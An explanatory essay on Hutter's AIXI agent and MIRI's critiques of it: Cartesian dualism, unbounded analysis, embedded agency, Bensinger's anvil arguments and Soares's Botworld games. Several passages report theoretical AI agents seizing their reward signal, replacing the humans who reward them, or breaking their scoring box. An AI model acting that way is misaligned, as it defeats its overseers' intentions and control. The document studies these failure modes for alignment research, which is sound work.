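# Why critics of AIXI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept using it as a reference model

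## What is AIXI, and what makes it a dualist model of an agent?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, introduced it in 2000. An agent that fits the definition starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings, learns about them from what it observes, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward over its lifetime. No one can build such an agent, since working out its choices exactly is beyond any computer. Researchers use it as a theoretical limit, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, still describe it as the best understood limit of machine intelligence. (Hutter is one of them, so this is partly a self-assessment.)

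The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of advanced AI. Its researchers objected that AIXI is defined as acting on its world from outside, which no real agent does. Nate Soares and Benya (also Benja) Fallenstein set out the institute's technical agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and Soares wrote about this problem separately in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015). Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant later surveyed it in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

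### Actions out, percepts in

In each cycle *k*, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. For a robot, the action might be a limb movement and the observation a camera image. The reward is a number, and nonzero rewards can be rare. In chess, the reward might be +1 for winning the game, −1 for losing it, and 0 on every other move. A policy is a rule that maps the history so far to the next action. The best policy yields the largest sum of rewards up to some final cycle *m*, called the horizon. An agent that maximized only the next reward would play chess very badly, because almost every move earns a reward of 0.

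*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) models the agent and environment as two Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries percepts back. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, and these work tapes are "mutually inaccessible". Most of the later dispute concerns this inaccessibility.

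If the agent knew its environment, it could in principle just compare every possible course of action and choose the best. Hutter himself says this is unremarkable. The problem is harder when the environment is unknown, and for that case he used an existing theory of prediction.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting a stream of bits. The hypotheses are all the programs that could be printing the stream. A program ℓ bits long gets prior weight $2^{-\ell}$, which is the chance that ℓ flips of a fair coin would produce it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations start with more weight, though no program starts at zero. Soares gives a counting argument for this: there are $2^N$ possible explanations *N* bits long, so any particular long one has to get less weight than a short one.

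When a new bit arrives, the predictor deletes every program that would have printed a different bit. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print 1 next. This is ordinary Bayesian updating. A program without randomness gives the observed data a probability of either one or zero, so updating means deleting the programs that give it zero and rescaling the weights of the rest.

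The method works well because its total error is limited. If the shortest program for the true stream has *K* bits, that program alone gives the stream a prior weight of at least $2^{-K}$. The stream's prior weight is also the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each bit that came up. Since this product can't fall below $2^{-K}$, it can't contain many small factors. Taking logarithms, Hutter shows that if the amount by which each probability falls short of 1 is squared, the squares add up to at most ½ · ln 2 · *K* over the entire infinite stream. For a stream whose shortest program has 100 bits, that is about 35. Solomonoff proved a similar result for streams with a random element, provided that a computer could calculate the probabilities behind them. Both results need the true source to be among the hypotheses, an assumption called realizability.

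### The equation

A Solomonoff predictor only watches. To get an agent, Hutter gave the programs an input: an environment is now a program that takes actions in and gives percepts out, and each percept may depend on earlier actions but never on later ones. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the resulting agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

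The formula is best read from the right. The letter *q* stands for a program, which represents a candidate environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. *U* is a universal Turing machine, a fixed computer that can run any program, and $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ is its output when it runs *q* on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The condition under the last sum restricts it to programs whose output matches a given string of observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The sum is therefore the total weight of the programs that produce the percepts the agent has already received, followed by one possible continuation.

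The square bracket contains the total reward in that continuation, from the present cycle *k* to the horizon *m*. Each Σ to its left averages over the percepts the agent might receive in a cycle, and each "max" selects the best action available in that cycle. The "arg max" at the front returns the best present action, whereas "max" would return that action's value.

The formula needs no separate instruction to learn, because the first *k* − 1 percepts are already fixed and any program that contradicts one of them fails the condition and drops out of the sum. The formula doesn't divide by the total surviving weight, as a true expected value would, because dividing every option by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Chance events need no special treatment either, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

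Someone has to choose the formula's sets of actions and percepts, its machine *U* (which determines how long each program is) and its horizon *m*. Versions with an endless lifetime replace the horizon with a discount on later rewards.

### A small example

Suppose there are only two possible environments, A with a program of 3 bits and B with a program of 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to one. The agent can take action L, which gives a reward of 0.5 in A and 0 in B, or action R, which gives 0 in A and 1 in B. With one cycle left, the expected reward is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for L and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for R, so AIXI takes L.

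If L brings no reward, AIXI rules out program A, which would have produced a reward of 0.5, and gives all the weight to B. If there is another cycle, AIXI takes R.

A horizon of two cycles shows why the formula alternates between sums and maxima. Either first action reveals which environment is real, so the second action can depend on the first percept. Starting with L gives 0.5 + 0.5 in A and 0 + 1 in B, for an expected total of 1.0. Starting with R gives 0 + 0.5 in A and 1 + 1 in B, for an expected total of 0.8. If an agent had to fix both actions beforehand, its best choice would be L twice, with an expected total of 0.8. Soares's short summary of AIXI simplifies this by describing a choice among fixed sequences of actions. Information is valuable here only for the reward it leads to, and AIXI needs no extra bonus for exploring.

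AIXI is optimal in the sense that it earns the highest average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. Shane Legg and Hutter later used this average to score agents, and the score is called the Legg-Hutter measure. AIXI can still do worse than a simpler policy in a particular environment. In the example, if B is the real environment, AIXI earns nothing in the first cycle, while a simple policy that always does R earns 1. But Hutter proved that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and strictly better in at least one.

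### AIXItl, the computable version

AIXI is uncomputable because the last sum in its equation runs over infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can determine whether a given program will ever print its next percept. Hutter at first described AIXI as "limit-computable", meaning that some ordinary program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, though without any signal that it has settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that with an endless lifetime, AIXI as Hutter had defined it is not even limit-computable. Part of the reason is that it is hard to detect when two actions have exactly the same value, even though choosing between them is then easy. Leike and Hutter constructed a limit-computable agent that comes within any chosen margin of the best value. Exact AIXI is uncomputable even with a finite lifetime.

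Hutter's answer to the problem was AIXItl, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* constructs in full. The *t* is a limit on running time per cycle, and the *l* is a limit on program length. AIXItl searches through policies, which are programs that could themselves serve as the agent, instead of calculating the equation. Each policy must output an estimate of its own future reward along with its action. A bad policy could give a high estimate, so a policy qualifies only if there is a formal proof that it never overestimates that reward.

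Before the first cycle, AIXItl checks every possible proof up to some maximum length and keeps the policies of at most *l* bits that a valid proof certifies. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining policies for *t* steps. A policy that has not finished by then gets an estimate of zero. AIXItl then takes the action with the highest estimate.

By that measure of provable estimates, AIXItl is at least as good as any certified policy within the limits. It can still pass over an excellent policy whose quality has no short proof. Each cycle takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ steps, in addition to a larger one-off computation to check the proofs. AIXItl is computable, but the factor $2^l$ is already about $10^{30}$ when *l* is only 100 bits, so nobody will run it on anything beyond toy problems.

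### Where the dualism sits

In the inner part of the equation, actions appear only as input to *U*, while percepts are the output that a program has to match. A hypothesis therefore gives probabilities for percepts given the actions, but none for the actions themselves. Leike and Hutter write that an environment "is not a joint probability distribution on actions and percepts". In the example, neither A nor B contains anything about whether the agent will take L, so taking L leaves the weights at 0.8 and 0.2 until a percept comes back. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in his proof that AIXI's predictions converge on the truth.

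The hypotheses also leave out the computation that chooses the actions. A program *q* may describe a robot's arms and battery, and what happens to them. But the maximisation happens outside the sum over *q*, on the agent's private work tape, where no environment can write. The inner maxima, for the cycles after *k*, are computed on the assumption that the same procedure will still be running correctly then. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because its actions respond to percepts but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Hutter, who invented AIXI, thus now accepts the critics' description.

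Adding AIXI to its own list of environments cannot repair this, because the environments on the list are computable and AIXI is not. As Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, AIXI therefore cannot represent itself as a part of the world or represent another AIXI in it. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent as consisting of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment.

The word "Cartesian" refers to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. In *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) defines the Cartesian boundary as a border that only sensory information and motor outputs can cross. He gives two examples of events that break it. A psychedelic mushroom changes how a person thinks, not only what they see. An anvil that an agent drops on its own head ends the agent's computation rather than giving it an unpleasant percept.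 Soares describes the boundary as a barrier with two slits, one for incoming sensory signals and one for outgoing motor signals.

A dualist agent is one defined as standing behind such a boundary, and AIXI is one of many. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy described the classical agent of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, as two channels, with no physical world in the model.

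An embedded agent, such as any human or computer, is part of the environment it acts on. *Embedded Agency* lists four properties that follow from this: the agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to those of everything around it.

Hutter and MIRI use "embedded" in different senses. Hutter's papers introduce AIXI as an agent "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment", by which he means that the agent and the environment are two machines connected by shared tapes. AIXI is not embedded in MIRI's sense, which would require the agent's work tape to be part of the environment's work tape.

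## Why study an agent that can never be built?

MIRI's researchers studied AIXI as an example of unbounded analysis, not as something to build. Unbounded analysis means working out how a program would behave if it had more computing power than any physical machine could supply. Yudkowsky (2015) lists AIXI as a central example of the method. A procedure that solves a problem under this assumption is an unbounded solution, and one that runs on real hardware is a bounded solution. Some unbounded solutions could run on an ordinary computer if it were absurdly large, but AIXI could not, because it is uncomputable.

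The case for working this way rests mostly on a story about chess.

### Poe's argument and Shannon's answer

In the 1830s American audiences paid to watch the Mechanical Turk, a figure that sat at a cabinet and seemed to play chess by clockwork. Edgar Allan Poe saw it in Richmond, Virginia, and argued in the Southern Literary Messenger in 1836 that a man was hiding inside. He was right, and some of his evidence was good, such as the slight movement he noticed under the Turk's left shoulder about two seconds before each movement of its arm.

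Poe also believed he could prove that no machine could play chess. In arithmetic, he argued, each step follows necessarily from the one before, so gears can carry out the steps, as they did in Charles Babbage's calculating machine. But "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", and even if the machine's own moves were fixed, its opponent's free choices would disrupt them. Poe concluded that only a mind could be operating the Turk.

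He saw that the real difficulty of chess is the number of possible moves, but not that a machine could go through all of them in a fixed order. Claude Shannon (1950) explained how in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. The machine lists every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on until every possible game has ended. (Every game ends, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw.) It scores each final position +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and then works backwards. A position where the machine moves next is worth the highest score the machine can reach from there, and a position where the opponent moves next is worth the lowest score the opponent can reach. In Shannon's illustration, which uses rougher scores, White has three possible moves. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. The method works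 even though the opponent chooses freely, because the machine has already considered every move the opponent might make.

AIXI's equation is structured much like Shannon's alternation of maxima and minima, but Hutter replaces the minima with averages because an unknown environment is not necessarily an opponent.

Shannon knew that nobody could use the full tree. He assumed about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves and 40 pairs in a game, which makes $10^{120}$ games. At one game per microsecond, he wrote, a computer would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. (His figures give about $10^{106}$.) He therefore spent most of the paper on shallow searches with approximate scores. Another 47 years passed before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That took both faster hardware and new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, a way to skip branches that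 cannot affect the choice of move.

### What the story is supposed to prove

MIRI's researchers told this story several times, not always to make the same point. The longest version, in Yudkowsky's Arbital dialogue *Solomonoff induction*, is about confusion. A person who can't solve a problem even with an infinitely fast computer is in Poe's position and does not yet know what kind of work the program has to do. Even after someone finds an unbounded solution, a practical one may still be decades away.

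Soares turned the story into a way of choosing problems. In a 2015 post on MIRI's approach, he asked what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, such as if they had a computer the size of Jupiter. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures with questions about them and scores the answers. A bounded version of AIXI would learn to answer very well, so in this sense researchers already know how to solve computer vision by brute force. But they could not write a program that makes as much diamond as possible, even with the Jupiter-sized computer. The program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and AIXI's hypotheses are opaque programs that it uses only to predict percepts. Soares wanted MIRI to work on problems like this one.

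The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the highest-scoring plan is probably to break it open and alter the scoring. So even the brute-force solution to computer vision relies on a Cartesian boundary.

Soares and Fallenstein used the example of Poe and Shannon to make a narrower claim about trust. They called trees and backtracking the "conceptual tools" of computer chess, and argued that without them it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut. They conceded that working technology has often come before its theory, but argued that some of the theory has to come first when mistakes can be fatal.

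This version seems the most defensible. It is close to a truism that unlimited computing power cannot make a problem harder, since a program can leave the extra power unused. But people can sometimes build a machine that works before they know how to solve the problem with unlimited computing power. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. It needed only explicit rules for that ending, not a general theory of chess.

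The dialogue's story is also weak evidence about how long such confusions last. In it, the confusion lasts for a century after Poe, but some of the people best placed to know were much less confused than he was. The Spectator reported in 1864 that Babbage, whose machine Poe had used as his contrast, thought automatons could in principle play every game of skill. Babbage had started to design one for noughts and crosses. In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the theorem that in chess either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw.

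Poe made a second argument that MIRI's versions leave out. The Turk sometimes lost, and he took this as a sign that it was not a machine, because the principle that let a machine win one game could be extended until it won them all. Shannon called this a non sequitur, since a machine that always wins is far harder to design than one that wins occasionally. Poe's reasoning was nearly right as unbounded analysis, though, because one principle does lead to perfect play with enough searching. His mistake was to assume that anything possible in principle is also feasible, and critics of unbounded analysis worry about the same mistake.

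### What Yudkowsky credits to AIXI

AIXI was the closest thing to Shannon's game tree for general intelligence. Yudkowsky called it "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory", after the frictionless objects in physics exercises. No real ball is like that, but a student who can't handle the ideal one won't manage anything more complicated. He credits Hutter with the first complete specification of an unbounded agent, though only in a Cartesian setting. Outside MIRI, according to Soares, the founders of DeepMind named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which developed the theory of AIXI, as one of four signs that it was time to start work on general AI.

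Yudkowsky also credits AIXI with giving critics their first exact example of an agent with the wrong goals. Before AIXI, anyone who explained how a proposed AI would go wrong could expect to hear that its designer hadn't meant that. Hutter's equation rules out this reply because its square bracket contains only rewards, with no term for what the programmers hoped to encourage by giving them. AIXI will therefore take control of the reward signal if that brings a larger total reward than doing the intended task. The equation alone implies that AIXI is indifferent to the programmers' intentions, but Yudkowsky's further prediction that such an agent would wipe out humanity also depends on assumptions about what the environment allows.

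### AIXI as exploratory engineering

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard made a more practical case in *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014). They took the term "exploratory engineering" from the engineer Eric Drexler, who used it for the study of devices that physical law permits but nobody can make yet. Their first example is the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 observation that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* could fit on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the whole Hebrew Bible on a smaller area than that.

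Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted similar foresight about AI. Existing methods of verification could check one particular system at a time. AIXI-like models let researchers prove things about whole classes of agents from their mathematical form, including agents that have to learn their own model of the world. They reported several results:

- Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would seize control of their own inputs, much as laboratory rats kept pressing a lever that stimulated the reward circuits in their brains.
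- Daniel Dewey showed that an agent that depends on people for its rewards will try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. He proposed agents that instead learn what people value from evidence.
- Hibbard found that an agent can avoid the rats' behaviour if it already knows something about its environment and its goals refer to its internal model of that environment, with no reward signal.
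- Orseau and Ring showed that if the environment can alter an agent's memory, a very simple agent that acts at random can sometimes do better than the most intelligent deterministic one.

Only the last of these concerns embedded agents directly. The others concern goals, and they would matter even if the Cartesian boundary were real.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard excluded AIXI itself because it is uncomputable, and relied on variants that need only finite computation. This is an odd place to draw the line, because a finite computation can still be physically impossible. Feynman's proposal was within the limits of physics, but a search through all programs of up to 1,000 bits would cover about $10^{301}$ of them, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. They admitted that they were stretching Drexler's term. Their example of the computer scientist Butler Lampson is a better precedent.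 In 1973 he used theoretical models to identify the "confinement problem", the problem of stopping a program from leaking the data it handles, which security researchers then worked on. Lampson's models were useful because they exposed a problem, whether or not anyone built from them. The results on AIXI-like agents can be useful in the same way, as long as real systems share the property that each proof depends on, such as maximizing a reward signal.

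### Two ways to miss the problem

One of the two dangers Yudkowsky warned of in unbounded analysis is simplifying away the very thing that was confusing. Suppose we ask how an AI could have good reason to trust a successor smarter than itself. With unlimited computing power, the AI can simply simulate the successor exactly and look at what it does. But to do that the AI must be larger than its successor, so the model leaves out the case that prompted the question. Yudkowsky's warning sign is that the paper was too easy to write. His remedy is to state what went missing as a new requirement and then try again. In this example, the new requirement is that the AI must judge its successor without predicting every action.

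The other danger is to move the confusion into a term that nobody defines. His example starts from a Cartesian agent, for which a short program exists if computing power is unlimited. Now let the boundary leak, so that the agent can take drugs or drop an anvil on its own head. A theorist might keep the old calculation and add something to it:

$$V(a) = \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward} \mid a] + R(a)$$

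Here $V(a)$ is the value of an action *a*. The first term on the right is the expected reward a Cartesian agent would calculate. The residual term $R(a)$ is the expected utility of all the action's effects that change the agent's processing or destroy its hardware.

Suppose a short route passes under a loose anvil and has an expected reward of 10, while a longer, safe route has 8. If *R* is −1 for the short route, the agent walks under the anvil, and if *R* is −5, it takes the longer route. The decision depends on *R*, but the theorist has given no method for calculating it. That would require the agent to know which object in the world is running its program, what a falling anvil does to that object, and how the damaged program would behave afterwards. This knowledge amounts to a model of the agent as part of its environment, which is what was missing at the start.

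The programmers could assign anvils a large negative number by hand, but they would then have to consider overheating, power cuts and upgrades too. Upgrades also change the agent's processing, but they might be worth having. Nobody could turn the formula into a program, even for an infinitely fast computer, although it looks like a solution.

Shannon mentions a similar case in his paper, a machine with a "dictionary" of all $10^{43}$ or so chess positions and the right move for each, which a chess master might supply. With enough memory, the machine would play well, but its designer would have learned nothing about how to choose a move, because the master chose them all.

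### When unlimited computing power removes the problem

Chess suits this method because Poe's question was how a machine with fixed motions could choose among moves, and the game tree shows how, regardless of speed. Practical programs kept the tree and searched less of it. Shannon also chose chess partly because its rules and goal are clear. AIXI works well as an idealisation for a similar reason, if the question is how an agent could learn about an unknown environment and act well in it.

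AIXI is a poor model for studying how an agent can be part of its environment. AIXI can consider every computable environment only because it is bigger than all of them, and nothing can be bigger than a world that contains it. A theory of embedded agents has to account for their limited size. Yudkowsky's objection to the AI that simulates its successor therefore also applies to AIXI.

Jacob Cannell, a reader of the MIRI post, raised a related worry. He suggested that starting from unlimited computing power might make the problem harder, because it tempts designers to project a detailed model of the world far into the future. Soares answered that spare computing power can always go unused. Another commenter replied that the assumption can still direct attention to the wrong question, and used Soares's own problem as an example. Soares had asked what happens to an agent's goal of making diamond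 when its model of the world turns out not to contain carbon atoms as basic objects. The commenter argued that this seems urgent because an agent with unlimited computing power can replace all its models with a single true one at the level of atoms or below. An agent with limited computing power would instead switch between several models of different detail, and its designers would need to keep the idea of a carbon atom connected across them. The commenter expected ordinary AI research to solve that problem anyway.

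Soares agreed that exact solutions were "clearly off the table" for an agent modelling a world that contains it. He was looking for missing concepts, and compared them to Judea Pearl's probabilistic graphical models, which gave a theory to people who had been building expert systems from ad hoc rules. Cannell answered that Pearl's models had taken over only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally displaced expert systems in most of the others. Cannell's account of what worked is a fair point against Soares, but it has less force against the claim about trust that Soares made with Fallenstein, because a system can work well before anyone can explain why it should keep working.

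The other commenter's objection is harder to answer because it concerns which problems get noticed. Unbounded analysis can still help with embedded agents, but not if the idealised agent is larger or more powerful than its world, as AIXI is by definition.

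## What goes wrong when AIXI is placed inside a world?

AIXI's critics also tested it by imagining a robot with AIXI or AIXItl as its control program, placing the robot in a physical or simulated world, and working out what it would do. Rob Bensinger, a writer at MIRI, did this informally in a series of posts in 2013 and 2014. Soares then did it with small games in which every rule is explicit. Both assumed that the robot had all the computing power it needed, so any failure had to come from AIXI's design.

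### Bensinger's three signs

Bensinger imagined a case in which someone manages to run AIXI and rewards it for scientific discoveries. AIXI is an excellent scientist, so its owners let it design its own experiments. It then drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

He called this error "immortalism". Every program AIXI considers keeps producing percepts, so AIXI can compare the percepts it might receive after the anvil lands but cannot consider receiving none.

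He took this as one sign that AIXI is Cartesian. Another was "preference solipsism", meaning that AIXI values only its own inputs. A robot running AIXItl could learn a lot about its hardware from its shadow, a mirror, the dent it leaves in a wall or a filing cabinet full of its specifications. Once it had found the circuit that registers rewards, it would take control of that circuit, like the agents Ring and Orseau had studied. But taking control of the circuit is weak evidence of dualism because, as Bensinger acknowledged, some agents without a Cartesian boundary would also do this, while some dualist agents would leave their rewards alone.

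His last sign was that AIXI does not improve itself. The robot might learn everything about the computer attached to its camera and still not treat that computer as the thing that makes its choices. It would then have no reason to expect better choices from better hardware. (This matters for AIXItl. Exact AIXI already has unlimited computing power.)

Bensinger traced all of this to one fixed rule, that the agent senses a given percept exactly when the environment program prints it. No evidence can change this rule, because AIXI has no hypotheses about it. He wanted to replace it with "bridge hypotheses", guesses about which physical events correspond to the agent's own sensations and calculations. The agent would give these guesses probabilities and update them like any others. Finding a precise theory of this kind is the problem he and Soares called naturalized induction.

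### Could AIXI learn to fear the anvil?

Adding programs that halt would let AIXI predict an end to its percepts, but Bensinger argued that such programs would never have enough weight to fix the problem. Suppose the shortest program that fits everything the robot has seen is 1,000 bits long, and an instruction to stop when the anvil lands takes another 20. The longer program then has about a millionth ($2^{-20}$) of the shorter one's weight. Both predict the same percepts until the anvil lands, so nothing the robot sees beforehand can change that ratio.

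Three specialists on AIXI commented on the posts anonymously, and Bensinger published one of the replies. The specialist who wrote it saw no real difference between an end to percepts and an endless run of one blank observation with the worst possible reward. A program can easily produce that blank stream, so AIXI already considers it. The specialist granted that an agent that has not yet learned what anvils do may well drop one on itself, but so may any learner, including a human, whether or not it knows its own algorithm. The specialist also thought that designers could address reward tampering by raising AIXI much as adults raise children, punishing dangerous experiments early. This might be easier than raising teenagers, the reply added, because AIXI explores no more than is rational.

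The specialist also had an answer about damage to the chip that runs AIXI. Suppose that after cycle 718 the robot stretches out its right arm when AIXI chooses the left. An environment that works this way is computable, so it is on AIXI's list, and AIXI can learn to allow for it. The answer works only if AIXI's history contains the action it chose, not the one the robot carried out, a distinction that Wyeth and Hutter later made precise.

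Bensinger took up several of these points in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), a dialogue between himself and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia proposes to train the robot with small punishments whenever it comes near a danger. Bensinger raises three problems:

- The robot learns to avoid what its trainers punish, so a danger they overlook will not deter it.
- Small punishments leave open the possibility of a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, and an agent that values information might jump to find out. An effective deterrent might have to be as large as all the reward the robot could ever earn, and then fear of it could dominate everything the robot does.
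- The robot can see its trainers' hands move towards the button before each punishment. When nobody is there, it may test whether the cliff still brings one.

Xia then suggests a special symbol for death, after which only more death symbols can appear. Bensinger gives the same answer as for halting programs. He says that for an agent that has seen only numbers, predicting death would be like predicting that the next item in the series is a pineapple. He concedes that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a Solomonoff predictor would strongly expect 2 and then zeros forever. But a robot's experiences as it approaches a cliff are unlikely to follow such a simple pattern.

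Xia's best argument is that any naturalized agent will presumably be computable, so a program that reasons like that agent must already be among the programs AIXI considers. If that program predicts better than its rivals, AIXI will come to rely on it. Bensinger answers that there will always be a simpler program that agrees with that one about the past but leaves out its predictions of death or drastic change.

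One of Bensinger's readers pointed out that the anvil combines two problems. The first is how to learn in a world where some mistakes are permanent. This problem was well known in reinforcement learning, and the early papers on AIXI set it aside by assuming ergodicity, which roughly means that an agent can recover from any mistake. The limit on Solomonoff induction's total error doesn't solve the problem, because it allows a few large errors and one may be fatal. Another reader noted that no agent can do well in every world of this kind, since an action that avoids permanent punishment in one world can lead to it in another. So the specialist was right that AIXI is not unusual in having this problem.

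The second problem, and the only one that involves the Cartesian boundary, is how to account for changes to the agent itself. Bensinger's most useful example is a hallucinogen. People who have never taken one can infer what it would do to them by watching its effects on others, because they know that they are the same sort of thing. AIXI can predict other people's brains very well, but it cannot infer from them what the drug would do to itself. Even if two physically identical AIXI robots met, neither could draw conclusions about its own calculations directly from the other's.

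### Botworld and the Precommitment game

Soares wanted cases where the failure was easier to pin down. In April 2014, MIRI released *Botworld 1.0*, a technical report by Soares and Fallenstein that is also a working Haskell program (MIRI 2014). The notes to MIRI's code describe Botworld as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes step by step under fixed rules. Robots move from cell to cell, carry items, and can inspect or destroy one another. Each robot's program is stored in registers, numbered slots of memory. The registers are part of the world, so other robots can read them.

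As Soares explained in *Exploring Botworld* (2014), he and Fallenstein put existing definitions of agents in awkward situations, such as having another agent read their source code, and looked for the smallest example of each failure.

Soares sketched a first example for a reader who had asked to see the mathematics. In it, a robot gives its visitor a prize only if the visitor's code is exactly the smallest program that never does anything. Another reader objected that AIXI is a learning agent and can't be expected to do well in a game it plays once. Soares's full version, the Precommitment game, therefore repeats forever, and the player keeps its memory between rounds.

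The game has two cells and lasts five steps. Rob, the player's robot, starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1. Omega, another robot, starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100 and shields that Rob can't break in time. At the end of the fifth step, the player scores the value of everything that robots in the left cell are holding. Omega is willing to trade its cargo for Rob's, and a perfect round goes like this:

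1. Rob moves right, into Omega's cell.
2. Rob waits with its registers in the form Omega requires, and Omega inspects them.
3. Both robots drop their cargo.
4. Rob picks up the $100.
5. Rob carries it home.

Omega needs to know that Rob really will drop its cargo, but it cannot simulate something as large as AIXItl. It looks only at Rob's first eight registers and checks for a program so simple that Rob is plainly committed. This may lead it to turn down some honest traders, but no one can cheat it. Registers 0, 1 and 2 hold the running program, the input and the output in every robot. The other five must contain the following:

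| Register | What Omega requires |
|---|---|
| 3 | The empty value |
| 4 | The command to drop the cargo |
| 5 | A wait loop that then starts register 6 |
| 6 | A program that copies the command into the output register and then starts register 7 |
| 7 | A second wait loop, which may then start any program at all |

A wait loop does nothing until the next step begins. It can detect the new step because Botworld empties the output register just before running each robot's program.

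Suppose Rob's machine runs AIXItl, with the input and output registers as its input and output channels. AIXItl chooses what goes into register 2, but it can't control the other registers that Omega inspects, because its actions don't include changing its own program. It can move right, drop its cargo and wait, but it can't put the wait loops where Omega looks for them. Training doesn't help, since every sequence of actions it could learn fails the inspection. Soares adds that even full AIXI, in an uncomputable Botworld, would never win the $100, "not even by accident".

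The code for the game includes a short program that wins every time. Soares admits that it is hardly rational, since he wrote it for this one game and it learns nothing. AIXItl's loss follows from the rules of the game, but no one has observed it because no computer could run AIXItl.

Soares used the game to challenge Hutter's claim that AIXItl is superior to any other algorithm within the same limits of time and length. A reader pointed out that the claim covers only algorithms whose performance has a formal proof. AIXItl still doesn't win the game, but the claim that the game refutes is more modest than Soares suggested.

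### Could AIXItl win with different wiring?

The failure depends on how Soares connected AIXItl to the robot. He considered also connecting its output to the program registers, but then AIXItl might overwrite itself. After the first step, it would be unclear what kind of agent was running, and Hutter's theorems would no longer apply. A reader added that the new agent would almost certainly replace itself with something useless before learning how the game worked.

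Another reader found a way around this. Rob's machine runs AIXItl as a virtual program and treats each of its outputs as a complete new program for the robot. Before running the new program, the machine saves a backup of itself. The new program has no access to the backup, must be written in a language in which every program eventually halts, and ends with an instruction to reload the backup, so AIXItl returns after each program finishes. To AIXItl, this is an ordinary environment in which its observations are descriptions of the robot and its actions are new programs, and it can learn which programs bring rewards.

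This reply seems to succeed against the game as Soares wrote it. Omega ignores everything after the first eight registers, so Rob could keep the backup in a later one and still pass the inspection. The agent is also still AIXItl in Hutter's sense, with a different set of actions. But the reply only moves the Cartesian boundary, which now surrounds the backup, and a designer has to protect the backup by hand. The reader admitted that AIXItl would still not understand that it could die, and that a stricter Omega might make demands about the backup too.

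A third reader blamed the "router", the part of the robot that turns AIXItl's output into actions. Soares's argument does not depend on how AIXItl chooses, so it would apply to any program with the same wiring. This reader also thought that people would do no better, since nobody can rewrite their own brain by force of will or stop it giving off heat. Soares answered that a human limitation is no reason to accept the same limitation in an ideal agent. He agreed that a variant of AIXItl could probably learn to win, but he thought using one was a backwards way to study self-modification when models designed for that purpose were available.

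So the game shows that Hutter's definition leaves the choice of channels to someone other than the agent, and that this choice can decide whether the agent wins. It doesn't show the stronger claim that AIXItl can't modify itself. An embedded agent would have to work out for itself which parts of the world its calculations affect.

### Two games about heat

Soares conceded that Omega's inspection was unrealistic, and designed a second game to show that an agent's calculations can matter even if nobody reads its code. In the 2014 version of Heating Up, Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect:

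| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2 each | 1 each |
| Rob exploits | Rob 3, Omega 0 | 1 each |

Rob can exploit Omega only after a long calculation, which heats Rob's hardware. A cautious Omega watches the temperature and defects if it rises. Rob does best by thinking very little, staying cool and getting 2. AIXItl works through a vast number of programs in every cycle, whatever it is about to do, so it is always hot and gets 1.

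A reader suggested that Rob could instead run hot all the time and mostly cooperate. Omega would then learn nothing from the temperature and might do better to stop relying on it. Soares replied that he had in mind an Omega that openly follows its rule whatever happens. Rob always loses a point against that Omega by running hot all the time.

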